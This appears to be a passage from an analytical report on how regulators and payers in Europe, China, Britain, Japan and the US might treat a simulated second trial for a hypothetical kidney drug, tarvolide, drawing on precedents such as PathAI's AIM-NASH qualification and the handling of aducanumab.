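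EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how PathAI built and tested the software. The company trained it on about 500,000 image patches and on scores from ten liver pathologists. Before locking the models, it tested them on two sets of slides it had kept out of the training, with pass marks fixed in advance. In the final validation, the software agreed with an expert panel at least as well as individual pathologists did on fat and scarring, and better than they did on inflammation and swollen cells.

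The acceptance covers only the locked version of the tool, used with one model of slide scanner and always with a qualified pathologist. A major change might require a new qualification, and any company that uses the tool in a drug application has to document even minor changes. The process was slow. PathAI received qualification advice in 2021, applied in June 2023 and got its opinion in February 2025.

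AIM-NASH lets one pathologist do work that took two or three before, but it doesn't replace patients. Every score comes from a patient's liver tissue, and another expert can examine the same slide and disagree. PathAI could also measure the software's errors against an expert panel's verdict on each slide. For a virtual patient on tarvolide, there is no tissue to check and no correct answer to compare with. The procedure is also meant for methods that can be used with more than one drug, so ordinary scientific advice would be more suitable for a simulation of tarvolide alone.

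### What did China encourage in June 2026?

In September, Yicai Global's *Digital Twins Push Into Clinical Trials, but Data, Regulation Hold the Key* (2026) reported a much more welcoming policy in China. It said that in June China's drug regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), and three other government departments had encouraged the use of virtual patients. Huxiu's *AI医生”卖不出去，“AI患者”却已经被标到了260多万* (2026), a longer Chinese version of the article, repeats this. Neither gives the title of the policy document.

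The closest match is China's revised standard for good clinical practice, which the NMPA issued with the National Health Commission and two other bodies on 8 June and which took effect on 1 September (Wang and Gao, *Navigating the New GCP*, 2026). The standard, *Good Clinical Practice for Drug Clinical Trials (Revised 2026)* (NMPA, 2026), does not mention virtual patients, digital twins or simulation. Its nearest provision is Article 13, under which new technologies and methods in drug trials must meet ethical, scientific and legal requirements. The article is meant to support new methods and set boundaries for them, according to the NMPA's *Question and Answer Document on Good Clinical Practice for Drug Clinical Trials* (2026).

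Unless the two articles refer to some other document, they made a general provision sound like a specific endorsement. A company could cite Article 13 when it uses a simulation to plan a trial, but Article 13 doesn't make the simulation's output evidence that a drug works. The standard governs how companies and hospitals run trials in people, and it defines a participant as an individual who receives the drug or belongs to the control group. It doesn't set out how many trials an approval needs or what could confirm the result of a single trial.

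Even the policy that the press described would not help tarvolide's maker much, because it was about simulating and improving plans before a real trial. Huxiu quotes a pseudonymous industry specialist who says it is still unclear which evidence digital twins may replace, and that companies can mostly use them only in very early research. Li Haiyan, who heads the drug trial office at Peking University Third Hospital, takes a similar view in Wu's *北医三院李海燕：我国药物临床试验总量居全球首位 新兴赛道跻身第一梯队* (2026), a Xinhua interview. She thinks the field is moving toward virtual trials, but says they are at an early stage everywhere and that there are three main obstacles: reliable data, computing power and regulators' acceptance of AI-generated evidence.

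China is investing in the field all the same. In September, ten government departments issued a five-year plan for the pharmaceutical industry that names "computational medicine" alongside AI and supercomputing, according to *1亿美元完成新药研发？* (Wu, 2026), a report in the business newspaper Yicai. The report also describes an experiment at Peking University Cancer Hospital, where Jiang Min's team began a virtual trial in 2023 alongside a real Phase 2 trial in breast cancer, with a digital twin of each participant. By 2024 the twins had correctly predicted the responses of all six patients enrolled by then. With so few patients, the true accuracy could be as low as 54%, but the design is good because each prediction can be checked against a real result.

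Another group, led by Zhao Yu, simulated a class of breast cancer drugs in many other tumours and picked out chordoma, a rare tumour of the spine and skull. Over five years, doctors gave one of the drugs to ten patients, and Zhao reports that it worked in eight. There was no control group, so this is weak evidence of benefit. The group used the simulation to find a possible use for the drugs, which was then tested in patients, whereas a simulated second trial would follow a trial in patients and be expected to confirm its result.

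### Britain and Japan

Neither Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) nor Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) seems to have taken a definite position on simulated trials as evidence that a drug works. Both countries take part in the ICH, so companies can use M15 as a common way to present a model to both regulators. Japan's health ministry also issued guidelines in 2020 on PBPK models and on exposure–response analysis. None of these guidelines commits either agency to accepting a simulation in place of a trial.

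Since 2024, Britain's MHRA has been able to rely on assessments by certain other regulators, including the FDA, the EMA and the PMDA, when it decides whether to approve a drug. If the FDA approved tarvolide on one trial and a simulation, the company could ask the MHRA to rely on the FDA's assessment instead of making the full case again. But the MHRA can still refuse, and such unusual evidence would give it a reason to look more closely.

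### One programme for several regulators

Companies usually plan one set of pivotal trials for all their main markets, because separate trials for each would cost far too much. The regulator that wants the most evidence therefore tends to determine the programme's size. The strictest regulator can vary with the question. The European Commission accepted the modelling for pembrolizumab's six-week schedule a year before the FDA did, but the EMA was stricter than the FDA about giving eslicarbazepine to young children.

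Aducanumab shows how far regulators can differ on the same trials. In December 2021, six months after the FDA approved the drug, the EMA's committee recommended refusing it, and a Japanese advisory committee put off its decision and asked for more data. Biogen withdrew its European application the following year.

Surrogate outcomes can divide regulators too. The FDA first approved Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2023 because it led patients' muscles to make a shortened version of a missing protein. Citeline's *Adaptive Pathways* notes that the EMA later recommended against authorising it. Tarvolide's trial also relies on a surrogate, so regulators could disagree about it in the same way even without a simulation.

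Suppose the FDA told tarvolide's maker that it would accept one 1,000-patient trial and a simulated second one. To sell the drug in Europe, the company would still need a trial that meets the EMA's eight conditions, and its best option might be a single 2,000-patient trial. If that trial succeeded, it could also come close to what the FDA's June draft calls "highly persuasive". The company would then have little need for the simulation in the United States or Europe, and it would have enrolled as many patients as in two 1,000-patient trials.

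### What insurers and health services want

Approval doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for a drug. After the FDA approved aducanumab, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, decided in April 2022 to restrict coverage of it and similar antibodies. If the FDA had approved one on a surrogate outcome, Medicare would pay for it only for patients in approved randomised trials. Biogen discontinued aducanumab in 2024.

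A regulator can approve tarvolide because it beats placebo, but European payers also want to know how much better it is than the kidney drugs they already buy. The EU began joint assessments comparing new drugs with existing treatments in January 2025, starting with cancer drugs and advanced therapies such as gene therapies, and will extend them to all new drugs in 2030. A simulation could estimate how tarvolide compares with its competitors, but the assessors would have to decide how far to trust the estimate.

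In Germany, the number of trials can affect a drug's price. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, whose assessments inform price negotiations, grades how certain a drug's added benefit is. Under its published methods, it generally requires at least two good trials for its highest grade, "proof", and a single good trial usually earns only an "indication". It makes exceptions under conditions much like the EMA's, including a p-value below 0.001. Tarvolide's 1,000-patient trial would reach that p-value about half the time. Nothing in the methods suggests that 1,000 virtual patients would count as a second trial. The company might therefore win approval with one trial and still have a financial reason to run another.
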